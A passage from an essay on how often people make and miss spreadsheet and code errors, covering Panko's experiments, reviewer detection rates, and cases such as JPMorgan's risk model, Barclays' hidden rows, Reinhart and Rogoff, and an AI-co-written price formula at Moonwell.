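The Wall Task results fit this formula well. With 25 cells and an error rate of 1.7 percent, the formula predicts that 35 percent of the sheets will contain an error, and 38 percent did. In the same paper, Panko wrote that a 1 percent error rate makes an error almost certain in a chain of ten or twenty cells, but the formula puts the chance at only 10 to 18 percent.

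Real workbooks are much larger than the Wall Task. Researchers have studied the spreadsheets that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had to hand over in legal proceedings. According to Panko, 9,120 of them contained formulas, with about 20.3 million formula cells in all, or roughly 2,200 per file. *Enron versus EUSES* (2015), which compares these files with another research collection, describes the files in both as relatively small. Another study of 65,806 spreadsheets on two organisations' servers found an average of more than 4,000 formulas.

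But people copy formulas, so 2,200 formula cells give fewer than 2,200 separate chances to make a mistake. Someone who prices 1,000 jobs writes one formula and copies it down the column. If that formula is wrong, all 1,000 results are wrong, but the builder has made only one mistake. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) therefore sets *n* to the number of root formulas, which are those the builder wrote rather than copied.

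Copying a formula can also introduce errors. Suppose the benefits multiplier is in F1 and the first job's wages are in B2. The formula `=B2*F1` is correct for that job, but when the builder copies it down one row, the software changes it to `=B3*F2`, which no longer points to the multiplier. The builder should have written `=B2*$F$1`, where the dollar signs keep the reference fixed. Counting only root formulas misses such mistakes.

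The 50-workbook audit gives a rough idea of how copying formulas affects the share of workbooks without errors. In a workbook with 2,200 formula cells, a 1 percent error rate means 22 wrong cells. At ten cells per mistake, those come from about two separate mistakes. If mistakes fell at random, about 11 percent of such workbooks would have none. If each cell were instead wrong independently of the others, almost no such workbooks would be free of errors.

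Errors are concentrated in some spreadsheets. Powell and colleagues examined 25 workbooks with the people who had built them and found 117 errors, an average of 4.7 per workbook. Two workbooks contained 66 of the errors, and 9 had none. If the errors had been spread randomly over workbooks of equal size, fewer than 1 percent of the workbooks would have had none. Differences in size explain some of this, but some people and organisations also build better spreadsheets than others.

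This clustering makes the formula overestimate how many workbooks contain an error. As an extreme example, suppose half of all builders never make mistakes and the other half get 7.8 percent of cells wrong. The average error rate is still 3.9 percent. The formula predicts that 98 percent of sheets with 100 dependent cells contain an error, but only about half would.

Some errors, like the 47 harmless ones, don't make the final result wrong, so the chance of a wrong total is lower than P, the chance of an error somewhere in the calculation.

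The same arithmetic applies to workbooks that AI models build, but *e* has to be measured by testing the models, and the independence assumption may fail in a different way. A model that misunderstands a rule may repeat the mistake wherever the rule applies, and so may every other copy of the model. A company could then have the same error in many workbooks, while the other formulas in them are more reliable than those a person would write.

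### Error rates in program code

People make errors at about the same rate when they write programs. Panko gives figures for four large sets of industrial code:

| Source | Errors per 100 lines |
|---|---|
| More than 6,000 code inspections in industry | 1.9 |
| National Software Quality Experiment | 2.0 |
| 2,500 inspections at Cisco Systems | 3.2 |
| 2.5 million lines of code at AT&T | 3.7 |

The close match between the error rate for code and the 3.9 percent for spreadsheets is partly luck, because a line of code and a spreadsheet cell are not the same amount of work, and inspectors don't find every error in code. But Panko sees similar rates across many kinds of mental work. In *Thinking is Bad*, he estimates that people get 0.5 percent or fewer of simple actions wrong, such as typing a word or pointing to a cell, but 2 to 5 percent of sentences, lines of code and formulas. He concludes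 that the errors come from the limits of human memory and attention, not from spreadsheet software. A person who moves the same calculation from Excel to Python still has those limits.

The biggest difference between software firms and most people who build spreadsheets is that the firms test their work far more. According to Panko's 2000 paper, software firms spend about a third of their development effort on formal testing, and 0.1 to 0.3 percent of lines still contain errors afterwards. Even if each step has only a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, a calculation with 1,000 independent steps has a 63 percent chance of containing an error.

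If Panko's explanation is right, we can't use human error rates to predict how often a model gets a formula wrong, because a model doesn't get tired or lose its place in a long sentence the way a person does.

### How confident builders are

People who build spreadsheets greatly underestimate their chance of making an error. Panko describes an experiment he and Featherman ran in which students who had just finished a spreadsheet estimated the probability that they had made an error in it. The median estimate was 10 percent and the mean was 18 percent, but 86 percent of the students had made an error. When the researchers told the class this and asked who thought they were among the 14 percent without errors, well over half raised their hands.

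Experienced builders are overconfident too. In Brown and Gould's study, experienced spreadsheet users were extremely confident in their work, although all of them had made at least one error without noticing. In the Wall Task experiment, students with wrong sheets were about as confident as students with correct ones. A builder's confidence therefore does little to help a reviewer decide which sheets to check.

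Telling people about their errors doesn't solve the problem. In another paper in the volume that Hermans and colleagues edited, Panko reports that feedback made people less confident and reduced their errors, but only slightly. A similar experiment by Goo reduced overconfidence somewhat but had no statistically significant effect on errors. Panko thinks everyday experience misleads people, because those who skip the checks finish sooner and those who catch a few errors as they work conclude that they are good at catching them.

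Appearance also affects how much people trust a sheet. Panko cites an experiment by Reithel, Nichols and Robinson in which participants rated their confidence in four spreadsheets, each small or large and well or poorly formatted. They had modest confidence in three but much more in the large, well-formatted one, even though a larger sheet has more places for errors. Reviewers may likewise trust an AI agent's workbook too much because it is neatly formatted.

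Some developers know about the errors they leave in their workbooks. When Powell and colleagues showed developers the errors they had found, many were not especially surprised. Some had known that a formula "wasn't quite right" but kept it because it gave the right answer, and others said that the result was close enough or that nobody used it any more.

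## How many spreadsheet errors reviewers find

Panko reports that people who searched a spreadsheet for errors found about 60 percent of them on average, across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total. Reviewers find nearly 90 percent of some kinds of error and less than 10 percent of others. They tend to do worse on logic errors and omissions, which make up most of builders' errors.

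### The inspection experiments

In most of these experiments, researchers seed a small, tidy spreadsheet with errors, ask people to look for them, and count how many each person finds. In 1993 Galletta and colleagues gave such a spreadsheet to 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students. The participants found 56 percent of the errors, according to Panko's *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), and nobody found them all.

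Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996), in *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, asked 113 MBA students to find eight errors in a one-page spreadsheet. They used five versions, on paper or on screen and with or without the formulas, to test whether presentation mattered. Overall, the students found about half of the errors.

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) also seeded eight errors, in a simple spreadsheet based on the 1993 task. Sixty undergraduates inspected it alone for 45 minutes and found 63 percent of the errors. They then inspected it again in twenty groups of three, which reported 83 percent. While working alone, the students were overconfident about how well they had done.

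Howe and Simkin (2006) gave 228 students a longer workbook, whose three worksheets covered a construction company's payroll, office expenses and five-year projections. Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, adapted the same workbook and seeded it with 42 errors. They asked 13 professionals, mostly accountants, and 34 accounting and finance students to correct each error in the file, while a program recorded which cells the participants selected and for how long.

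The lowest rate, 37 percent of errors found, comes from a 2004 thesis by Anderson, which Aurigemma and Panko summarise. In that study, 65 people with an average of 6.8 years of spreadsheet experience used a simulation of Excel to inspect a sheet with 15 planted errors.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Errors | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galletta and colleagues, 1993 | 30 accountants, 30 MBA students | Seeded | 56% |
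| Galletta and colleagues, 1996 | 113 MBA students | 8 seeded | About 50% |
| Panko, 1999 | 60 students | 8 seeded | 63% |
| Anderson, 2004 | 65 experienced users | 15 seeded | 37% |
| Howe and Simkin, 2006 | 228 students | 43 seeded | 67% |
| Bishop and McDaid, 2008 | 13 professionals | 42 seeded | 72% |
| Bishop and McDaid, 2008 | 34 students | 42 seeded | 58% |
| Aurigemma and Panko, 2010 | 44 students | 97 natural | 56% |

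Howe and Simkin's 67 percent is probably too high. Bishop and McDaid quote it alongside the experiment's rates for each type of error: 54 percent for formula errors, 60 for breaches of company rules, 66 for clerical errors such as misspellings, and 72 for data entry errors. These can average 67 percent only if about half or more of the errors were in data entry. In Bishop and McDaid's nearly identical workbook, only 8 of the 42 were. If Howe and Simkin's workbook had a similar mix, the average would be about 60 percent.

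Panko later wrote that Anderson's sheet had 14 errors, but the full list has 15. The detection rates for those 15 errors do average about 37 percent.

Anderson's experienced users found a much smaller share of the errors than the students in any of the other experiments. But the sheets contained different errors, and some of those in Anderson's were very hard to see, so the lower share doesn't mean that the experienced users were worse reviewers.

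### Seeded and natural errors

Aurigemma and Panko tested how well reviewers find errors that nobody planted. They took spreadsheets that business students had built for an earlier experiment, each a two-year income forecast for a company. The 44 they analysed contained 97 errors. Each reviewer, also a student, received one spreadsheet without knowing whether it had any errors, and listed the cells they thought were wrong and how they would fix them. The reviewers found 54 of the 97 errors, or 56 percent.

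Aurigemma and Panko also divided the errors into planning errors, where the builder started with the wrong idea, and execution errors, where the builder had the right idea but entered it wrongly. Execution errors are roughly the same as mechanical errors, and planning errors include most logic errors. Reviewers found 39 of 81 planning errors (48 percent) and 11 of 16 execution errors (69 percent).

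These figures are slightly inconsistent. The two types account for all 97 errors, yet a note in the paper mentions four more that the researchers could not classify. The detections by type add up to 50, but the paper's total is 54. The overall detection rate is between 52 and 56 percent, depending on how one resolves this. The findings section also mentions 33 reviewers where the rest of the paper has 44, and it repeats the 48 percent as if it applied to all errors. On any of these readings, reviewers missed nearly half of the errors.

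Reviewers may find similar shares of seeded and natural errors on average even when the two sets of errors differ. Software engineers sometimes seed a program with errors to estimate how many natural ones remain. Aurigemma and Panko report that this has worked for errors that are easy to find but failed for those that are hard to find, so they want seeded errors to match natural ones in kind, frequency and visibility.

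People do even worse at finding their own natural errors, at least on the Wall Task. Panko taught students for 20 minutes how to look for errors, then asked them to check their own sheets. Of the 19 students with wrong sheets, only three ended up with a correct one, and twelve made no changes. According to the paper, five others made changes but still had the wrong answer, including one who went from two errors to three. These groups add up to 20 students, not 19, so one of the counts is wrong. The students whose sheets were already right all left them unchanged.

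Panko suspected that the thinking that led to a mistake also hid it from the person who made it. But most errors in that experiment were omissions, so the students may have failed because omissions are hard to notice. In the 2007 paper, Panko cites proofreading research that doesn't support the belief that people are bad at catching their own errors, but also evidence that they struggle to notice their own omissions and misjudgments. Someone reviewing an AI model's workbook has the advantage of not having made the mistakes in it, but may misread the task in the same way as the model.

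### Detection by type of error

Citing the 1999 experiment, Panko writes that reviewers' detection rates approach 90 percent only for typing and pointing mistakes in short formulas. Reviewers catch a far smaller share of logic errors, omissions, and mechanical errors in long formulas. The table below combines this figure with the rates for natural errors and most of Anderson's list.

| Error | Share found | Source |
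|---|---|---|
| Mechanical error in a short formula | Close to 90% | Panko |
| Execution errors, natural | 69% | Aurigemma and Panko |
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% | Anderson |
| Sum includes extra cells | 57% | Anderson |
| Operations in the wrong order | 57% | Anderson |
| 25 typed in place of a reference to cell C25 | 55% | Anderson |
| Sum covers only part of the range | 52% | Anderson |
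| Planning errors, natural | 48% | Aurigemma and Panko |
| Formula adds the wrong cell | 42% | Anderson |
| Formula adds when it should multiply | 38% | Anderson |
| Typing mistake in the data | 32% | Anderson |
| Sum of values that should not be added | 17% | Anderson |
| Number stored as text | 15% | Anderson |
| Error in a lookup formula | 6% | Anderson |
| Date affected by the year-2000 problem | 2% | Anderson |

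Reviewers in Anderson's experiment missed even the easiest error more than 40 percent of the time. They missed errors most often in cells that looked normal. For example, a number stored as text looks like any other number, but Excel's SUM function skips it, so the total is too low. To notice this, a reviewer has to know it can happen and check for it.

Errors involving the same function can differ in how easy they are to find. Anderson's sheet had two errors involving COUNTIF, which counts the cells that meet a condition. Reviewers found one 51 percent of the time and the other 8 percent of the time.

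Typing 25 in place of C25 hardcodes a value inside a formula. Only 55 percent of these experienced users found that error, even though they were checking a small sheet for mistakes.

### Why omissions are hard to notice

A reviewer who reads every formula can establish whether the cells on the sheet are right, but not whether any necessary cells are missing. Panko points out that a builder who forgets a cost is unlikely to leave a blank row for it. If the builder forgets one of a company's ten important costs, the reviewer sees nine labelled costs, nine plausible amounts and a total that adds them correctly. A reviewer who checks one cell at a time will approve them all.

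The error that Anderson's reviewers found most often was a formula that left out a variable, probably because the variable was still on the sheet and a reader could see that the formula didn't use it. Reviewers are likely to find far fewer omissions when the missing item has no cell at all, so a single detection rate for all omissions can mislead.

Panko adds that reviewers tend to be especially bad at spotting omissions caused by the builder's misunderstanding of the situation. A reviewer with the same misunderstanding will think the sheet is complete.

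Reviewers can catch some omissions by starting from the specification instead of the sheet. The text of the Wall Task contains eleven numbers. A reviewer who looks for each one in the sheet will discover that the crew size is missing without reading any formulas. This works only for things that the specification mentions. If the contractor forgot to say that the job needs scaffolding, the sheet will match the text and still be incomplete.

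Reviewers may also need someone to explain what the spreadsheet is for and how it works. Panko describes an experiment by Joseph which confirmed that it helps to begin an inspection with a meeting to explain this, especially when the spreadsheet's logic is complex.

### Showing the formulas

In a 1996 experiment by Galletta and colleagues, some participants could see the spreadsheet's formulas and others saw only the resulting numbers. Those who could see the formulas did not find more errors. A printed version with each formula in small type under its result did not help either.

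This seriously challenges the idea that live formulas make errors easier to catch, but the test was limited. The sheet fitted on one page, so participants without formulas could have redone much of the arithmetic themselves, which they couldn't have done with a workbook of several thousand cells. If the groups were of equal size, the main comparison was between about 45 people with formulas and 45 without, which could have been too few to detect a small benefit. The participants were also students, and those with formulas may not have used them much.

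People using the printed version with built-in formulas seemed to flag fewer correct cells as errors. So formulas may help reviewers confirm that work is correct even when they don't help them find mistakes. That would save time and prevent some harmful "corrections".

### Making formulas more readable

Excel lets users name a cell or range and use the name in formulas. The labour formula `=B5*B6*B7*B8*B9` could then become `=Crew*Days*Hours*Wage*Benefits`. The named version looks easier to check, and writers on spreadsheets have often recommended using names.

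McKeever and colleagues tested the advice to use range names by giving novices workbooks with planted errors, adapted from Howe and Simkin's. Their first experiment, reported in *An Exploratory Analysis of the Impact of Named Ranges* (2009), suggested that novices did worse at finding errors when their workbook had range names. The researchers warned that they might have used too many names or made the formulas too long.

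A more tightly controlled experiment followed in *How do Range Names Hinder Novice Spreadsheet Debugging Performance?* (2010). Novices again found fewer errors when the workbook had range names, and the difference was statistically significant even for formulas whose error didn't involve a name. Removing many of the names helped only a little. McKeever and McDaid suspect that names increase the reader's mental load and overconfidence. In *Effect of Range Naming Conventions on Reliability and Development Time* (2011), names didn't make novices faster or more accurate at building formulas either.

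These experiments don't show how range names affect experts. But many people who receive a workbook from an AI agent are not experts, and an agent that names every input to make its formulas readable may make the formulas harder for those people to check.

### Looking at more cells

Bishop and McDaid found from their recordings that participants who viewed more cells corrected more errors. The number of cells viewed accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in errors corrected. A cell counted as viewed if a participant selected it for more than 0.3 seconds or edited it.

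Bishop and McDaid (2008) built a tool that highlights the cells a reviewer hasn't looked at yet. *Spreadsheet End-User Behaviour Analysis* reports their test of it with 16 software students, half of whom had the tool. Those with the tool viewed 90 percent of the cells, compared with 64 percent for the others, but they corrected only slightly more of the errors, 62 percent compared with 59. Both groups corrected 63 percent of the formula errors.

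With only 16 people, the test could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the large increase in cells viewed produced very little improvement. The earlier correlation may mean that careful reviewers both open more cells and think harder about each one. If so, making a less careful reviewer click on every cell would not make them think harder about what is in it.

The recordings also showed that where a formula repeated along a row or down a column, reviewers usually checked the first cell and skipped many of the others. Students did this more than professionals. The shortcut saves time, but reviewers who take it can miss a cell that differs from the first. In one row of the projections worksheet, the first four years contained a growth formula and the fifth contained the typed number 235600. Someone who checked only the start of the row would have missed it.

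### Experience, time and instructions

The evidence on whether experience helps reviewers find errors is mixed. In the 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues, accountants found slightly more errors than MBA students, but Panko reports that experienced spreadsheet users found no more than inexperienced ones. Powell and colleagues, however, say that expertise in both accounting and spreadsheets contributed to success in the same experiment.

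Bishop and McDaid found a clear advantage for professionals, who also worked faster, taking an average of 28 minutes to the students' 36.

| Type of error | Number seeded | Corrected by professionals | Corrected by students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical, such as misspellings | 4 | 17% | 11% |
| Breach of a company rule | 4 | 85% | 65% |
| Data entry | 8 | 68% | 63% |
| Formula | 26 | 79% | 63% |

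They suggest that Galletta and colleagues found no such advantage because participants in that study rated their own expertise. But the newer experiment included only 13 professionals, who had agreed to take part and had no time limit, whereas the students worked during a 60-minute class.

Experience also didn't help reviewers correct one simple mistake. A formula used an expense limit of 7,000, but the instructions on the sheet gave it as 70,000. Only 38 percent of the professionals corrected it, compared with 58 percent of the students. Bishop and McDaid think the professionals may have understood the formula so easily that they didn't look closely at the number.

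People find more errors if they can't stop early. The students in the 1999 experiment had to keep working for the full 45 minutes, and they found 63 percent of the errors. *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko 2006) describes another group who could leave when they felt they had done all they could. They stopped after 32 minutes on average and found 52 percent. In the 1996 experiment, people who worked on paper also took longer and found more errors than those who worked on screen.

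The errors reviewers find also depend on what they think they are looking for. Howe and Simkin told their students that the workbook might contain spelling errors, and the students found 66 percent of the clerical errors. Bishop and McDaid's participants found very few clerical errors, and most of the professionals among them thought such errors irrelevant.

Drawing reviewers' attention to one kind of error may make them miss others. In *Does an awareness of differing types of spreadsheet errors aid end-users*, Purser and Chadwick (2008) had professionals and students look for errors before and after learning about error types. Afterwards they were better at spotting qualitative errors, which do no harm yet but may later. Powell and colleagues point out that participants also found fewer of the errors that made a number wrong. A reviewer whose checklist mostly covers hardcoding and layout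 could have the same problem.

*Effects of error factors and prior incremental practice on spreadsheet error detection* (2001) reports that detection depends on the type of error, how prominent it is, and how much practice the reviewer has had. According to Powell and colleagues, practice helped more with logic errors and omissions than with mechanical errors.

Using a spreadsheet can also reveal errors, but people add new ones as they go. Powell and colleagues describe an experiment by Teo and Tan in which 70 participants built a sheet and then changed some of its inputs to see what would happen. Only 13 corrected any errors. Together they fixed 39 percent of the mechanical errors and 30 percent of the logic errors and omissions, but their new mistakes offset the gain.

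### How many errors remain after a review

If *e* is the cell error rate before the review and *d* is the detection rate, the rate afterwards is:

remaining error rate = *e* × (1 − *d*)

The detection rate is an average over the types of error in the sheet, weighted by how common each type is. If type *i* makes up a share *wᵢ* of the errors and reviewers find a share *dᵢ* of that type, then:

*d* = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + …

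Of the natural errors that Aurigemma and Panko studied, 84 percent were planning errors and 16 percent were execution errors. Reviewers found 48 percent of the planning errors and 69 percent of the execution errors, so the overall detection rate was *d* = 0.84 × 48% + 0.16 × 69%, or about 51 percent. If half of the errors had been execution errors, the same reviewers would have found about 59 percent. A study that seeds a high proportion of execution errors can therefore overstate how many errors reviewers would find in real work.

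In a typical case, 3.9 percent of cells contain errors, the average in the building experiments, and a reviewer detects 60 percent of them. The review leaves errors in 3.9% × 0.4 = 1.56 percent of cells. A chain of 100 cells would probably still contain an error. The chance of at least one falls from 98 percent to 1 − 0.9844¹⁰⁰, or about 79 percent. With a detection rate of 51 percent, the chance would be about 85 percent.

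This calculation assumes that reviewers correct every error they find, but they don't always. One formula in the workbook used by Bishop and McDaid took the wrong cell from another worksheet and multiplied it by four to get a yearly figure. The right cell already held a yearly figure, so the multiplication was also a mistake. Of the 13 professionals, 11 (85 percent) noticed a problem, but only five (38 percent) corrected it fully. Most of the other six replaced the cell reference but left the multiplication.

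If reviewers correctly fix a share *c* of the errors they detect, the remaining error rate is *e* × (1 − *d* × *c*), plus any new errors they introduce. For example, with *d* at 60 percent and *c* at 90 percent, 1.8 percent of cells would still be wrong, compared with 1.56 percent if reviewers correctly fixed every error they detected.

People who review AI-built workbooks have the same limits of attention, so they could detect a given type of error at a similar rate. But the mix of errors could be quite different. If models seldom refer to the wrong cell but often misinterpret what the user wanted, more of their errors will be hard for people to detect, and *d* will fall.

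The experiments also favoured the reviewers, who knew that their job was to find errors and had sheets small enough to read in under an hour. Someone who skims an agent's finished workbook before a meeting will presumably find fewer errors.

### Adding more reviewers

Having several people inspect the same sheet raises the detection rate. Powell and colleagues cite an experiment by Panko and Halverson in which individuals found about a third of the errors and groups found about two-thirds. In Panko's 1999 experiment, working in groups of three helped most with the errors that individuals found hardest to detect.

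No group found an error in its meeting that none of its members had found alone, and one group lost an error that a member had found. A team could apparently do as well by combining its members' separate lists. Bishop and McDaid pooled the corrections of every possible trio of students in their experiment and found that, on average, a trio would have corrected 81 percent of the errors.

Both results would be higher if each reviewer had the same independent chance of finding every error. Three reviewers who each miss 37 percent of errors would together miss 0.37³, or about 5 percent, and so find 95 percent instead of 83. For Bishop and McDaid's students, the same calculation gives 93 percent instead of 81. The actual results are lower because some errors are hard for everyone to find, so reviewers tend to miss the same ones.

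Suppose half of the errors are easy, with a detection rate of 90 percent, and the other half are hard, with a rate of 30 percent. One reviewer finds 60 percent of all errors on average. Three reviewers miss 0.1³ of the easy errors and 0.7³ of the hard ones, or about 17 percent of the total. Panko's groups of three missed the same share. If all errors were equally hard to find, three reviewers would miss only 6 percent.

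The next table applies both assumptions to the chain of 100 cells with an initial error rate of 3.9 percent.

| Reviewers | Chance of an error if all errors are equally hard to find | Chance of an error if half are easy and half are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 1 | 79% | 79% |
| 2 | 47% | 62% |
| 3 | 22% | 49% |
| 5 | 4% | 28% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 5.4% |

To bring the chance of a remaining error below 5 percent, a company would need five reviewers in the first case and eleven in the second. Few companies would pay for either. Even eleven would not be enough if some errors are very hard for anyone to spot, like the lookup error that only 6 percent of Anderson's reviewers found.

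Giving the second reviewer a different job may be more useful. If the first reads the formulas, the second could check that everything in the specification appears on the sheet. That would give the second reviewer a better chance of finding omissions that the first is likely to miss.

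## Known failures: errors that review missed and errors that shared files exposed

Experiments measure how often people miss errors in small spreadsheets they know they are checking. For a few real failures, court filings, a Senate investigation and accounts by the people involved record who had the file, what they overlooked and how the error was found. These cases are known because someone found the errors and they were costly or embarrassing, so they can't be used to estimate how often reviewers miss errors. The inspections of working spreadsheets are a better guide to that.

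### JPMorgan's risk model

In 2012 the US bank JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will repay their debts. Traders in its Chief Investment Office had built positions so large that the press called one trader the London Whale.

The bank limited such bets partly through value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. At the 95 percent level, losses should exceed the VaR on only about one day in twenty. In January 2012 the bank's VaR was over its limit, and the office wanted to replace the model that calculated it. In internal emails from that month, listed in the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), employees predicted that the new model would cut the office's VaR by 44 percent, to $57 million. They wrote in one email that "limit issues should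 therefore cease" and in another told a colleague to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation".

The bank's model reviewers examined the new model before it came into use. In a draft review, they noted that staff calculated VaR manually from spreadsheets, a process they called "error prone, and not easily scalable". They asked the office to re-examine the quality of its data but told it to go ahead. When the new model took effect on 27 January, the whole bank's VaR fell by $53 million to $108 million, below the limit of $125 million.

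A task force of the bank's managers later investigated the losses. It found that people had to copy and paste data from one spreadsheet to another to run the model. It also found a wrong formula. The model needed the relative change in certain rates from one day to the next, and its developer had meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates. The spreadsheet divided by their sum:

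intended: (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

actual: (new − old) / (new + old)

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every change came out at half its proper size. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the intended formula would give 9.5 percent and the actual one 4.8 percent. Smaller changes make a portfolio look less risky. The task force thought the error had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR, but it could not establish by how much. The error may not have affected every instrument in the portfolio, and changes in the correlations between instruments would have partly offset it. The new model also used a different method from the old one, so this formula alone does not explain the 44 percent drop.

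In April the office noticed a separate problem with its market data, which had made VaR about $10 million too low for five trading days. The formula error was discovered only after the losses led the bank to re-examine the model. On 10 May the bank announced that it had returned to the old model, after using the new one for about three and a half months. The task force could not tell when the wrong formula had entered the spreadsheet.

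The error was only one cause of the losses. Traders kept adding to the portfolio, which grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later, and managers had other warnings, including breaches of other risk limits. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), which announced the task force's report, states that a committee of the bank's board agreed with the report's substance, but that regulators might see the facts differently.

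### Barclays and the hidden rows

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, Barclays agreed to buy its US business and had to list the contracts it would take over. The list was an Excel file with no important formulas, but part of its meaning was in the formatting. Hidden rows included 179 contracts that Barclays did not mean to buy.

Finextra's *Excel error leaves Barclays with unwanted Lehman assets* recounts what happened next, based on a court motion by Barclays' law firm, Cleary Gottlieb. Barclays sent the firm the file at 7:48 p.m. on 18 September. It had nearly 1,000 rows and more than 24,000 cells, and the firm had to turn it into a PDF for the bankruptcy court's website by the end of the day. At around 11:30 p.m., according to the ABA Journal, a second-year lawyer asked a first-year colleague to reformat it. IT World Canada reports that the firm sent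 the PDF to the court at 11:37 p.m.

The first-year lawyer had given every row a normal height, which made the hidden rows visible because Excel hides a row by setting its height to zero. According to Above the Law, a legal news site, the lawyer did not notice that some rows were hidden or that they had reappeared. The sale closed on 22 September with the 179 extra contracts on the list. Barclays or its lawyers noticed them on 1 October, 13 days after the filing, and Cleary Gottlieb had to ask the court to exclude them.

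The conversion also removed the evidence of the mistake. A reader could have checked which rows were hidden in the Excel file, but in the PDF the 179 contracts looked like all the others. A reviewer of the PDF could have found the error only by comparing it with the original or by knowing which contracts Barclays wanted.

An AI agent could easily make the same mistake. Common programming tools for reading workbooks return hidden rows along with visible ones unless the program checks for them. An agent that copies such a list into a new file could include rows the user had hidden, and nothing in the new file would show that they had been hidden.

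### Reinhart and Rogoff's missing countries

In May 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt", a paper that politicians later cited to argue for cutting government spending. It reported that in 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009, average growth was between about 3 and 4 percent a year when public debt was below 90 percent of a country's annual economic output, but −0.1 percent when debt was higher.

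Other researchers tried and failed to reproduce these figures, including Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst. Reinhart and Rogoff had never published their working spreadsheet, but they sent it to Herndon when he asked, in early April 2013. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) reported their findings from the spreadsheet in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, first released on 16 April, less than two weeks after they received the file.

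The spreadsheet listed the countries in rows 30 to 49, but the formula averaged only rows 30 to 44, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Experienced reviewers in Anderson's experiment missed a similar error, a sum that covered only part of its range, almost half the time.

Of the five countries, only Belgium affected the high-debt average, because the other four had no high-debt years in the data that the authors used. The published figure averaged seven countries, each counted once, and came to −0.1 percent. Belgium's growth in its high-debt years averaged 2.6 percent. Adding it as an eighth country gives:

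(7 × (−0.1) + 2.6) / 8 ≈ 0.2 percent

So the range error lowered the result by about 0.3 percentage points, which is also the figure that Herndon and his co-authors give.

They estimated that growth at high debt averaged 2.2 percent, 2.3 points above the published figure. The range error alone accounts for only about an eighth of that gap. Most of the rest comes from two decisions about method, which Reinhart and Rogoff defended.

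The spreadsheet left out some early post-war years for which Herndon and colleagues say data were available. As a result, the sample had only one high-debt year for New Zealand, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6 percent.

The other was how to weight the countries. Reinhart and Rogoff averaged each country's high-debt years first and then averaged the countries. Writing in LSE's *Public debt GDP growth and austerity*, Pollin objects that this gave New Zealand's single bad year as much influence as 19 years of data from another country. That country was the United Kingdom, where growth in those years averaged 2.4 percent. Averaging only these two countries shows how much the choice matters:

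- counting each country once: (−7.6 + 2.4) / 2 = −2.6 percent
- counting each year once: (−7.6 + 19 × 2.4) / 20 = 1.9 percent

There is some reason to weight by country. Nineteen consecutive years in one country are not 19 independent tests of how debt affects growth, and counting them separately lets countries with long spells of debt dominate the average. But giving a single year the same weight as 19 is also hard to defend.

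In *Reinhart and Rogoff: Responding to Our Critics*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) accepted that they had made a calculation error but disputed the other criticisms. In October, Rogoff (2013) also conceded that the formula had left out some countries, but he accused the critics of misrepresentation and of ignoring the pair's later work. Anyone who opened the spreadsheet could see which rows the formula covered, and this settled the argument about the range. The critics could also see which weighting method the pair had used and calculate what difference another would make, but this could not settle the argument about weighting.

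The researchers who had failed to reproduce the result had no such help. A mismatch with a published number may come from different data, a different method or a mistake on either side. Someone who gets a direct answer from an AI model faces much the same difficulty.

### A price formula co-written by an AI model

A software failure in February 2026 involved an AI model, but it is weaker evidence about review than the older cases. The failure occurred at Moonwell, a lending service that runs on a blockchain. Borrowers deposit cryptocurrency as security for their loans, and if the deposit's value falls too far, anyone may repay part of the loan and take some of the deposit in return. Moonwell gets its prices from programs called oracles.

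One oracle began reporting a price of $1.12 for a token called cbETH, when its market price was around $2,200. The token was worth about 1.12 ether, another cryptocurrency. The formula had evidently used that exchange rate without multiplying it by the dollar price of ether, much as the Wall Task formula left out crew size.

People and automated traders quickly took advantage. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* reports that borrowers lost 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million at the market price. Moonwell was left with about $1.8 million in loans that the remaining deposits did not cover.

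Protos traces the error to a code change that a core Moonwell contributor submitted with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, also links the loss to code the model co-wrote. So the error got past at least the person who submitted it, but it is unclear who else read the code or how carefully.

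It is also unclear how much the AI model is to blame. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, a security auditor at first blamed Claude but later said that even senior developers could have made the same mistake. Moonwell had already lost almost $3.7 million in November 2025, when another oracle mispriced a different asset.

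### Having the file and finding the error

Having the file did not ensure that anyone found the error. JPMorgan's reviewers knew the spreadsheets were error-prone but approved the model. Cleary Gottlieb had the original list of contracts, and Reinhart and Rogoff had their own spreadsheet for three years after the paper came out.

Outsiders could see that Reinhart and Rogoff's result was hard to reproduce, and perhaps suspect a mistake, but they could not have identified the range error without the spreadsheet, which showed which rows the formula had averaged. Herndon also had a reason to look closely, because he had tried and failed to get the same numbers. Similarly, JPMorgan found its formula error after large losses had given the bank a reason to doubt the model. In both cases, the file was most useful once someone already suspected that something was wrong.

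That pattern may partly reflect which errors become public. If Reinhart and Rogoff had refused to share their spreadsheet, other people might never have found the range error. People are also less likely to trace a wrong direct answer to a particular mistake, because there is no calculation to examine. A collection of known failures will therefore contain many errors in spreadsheets and code even if direct answers are wrong just as often.

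With hindsight, a simple check would have exposed each of the four errors:

| Case | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
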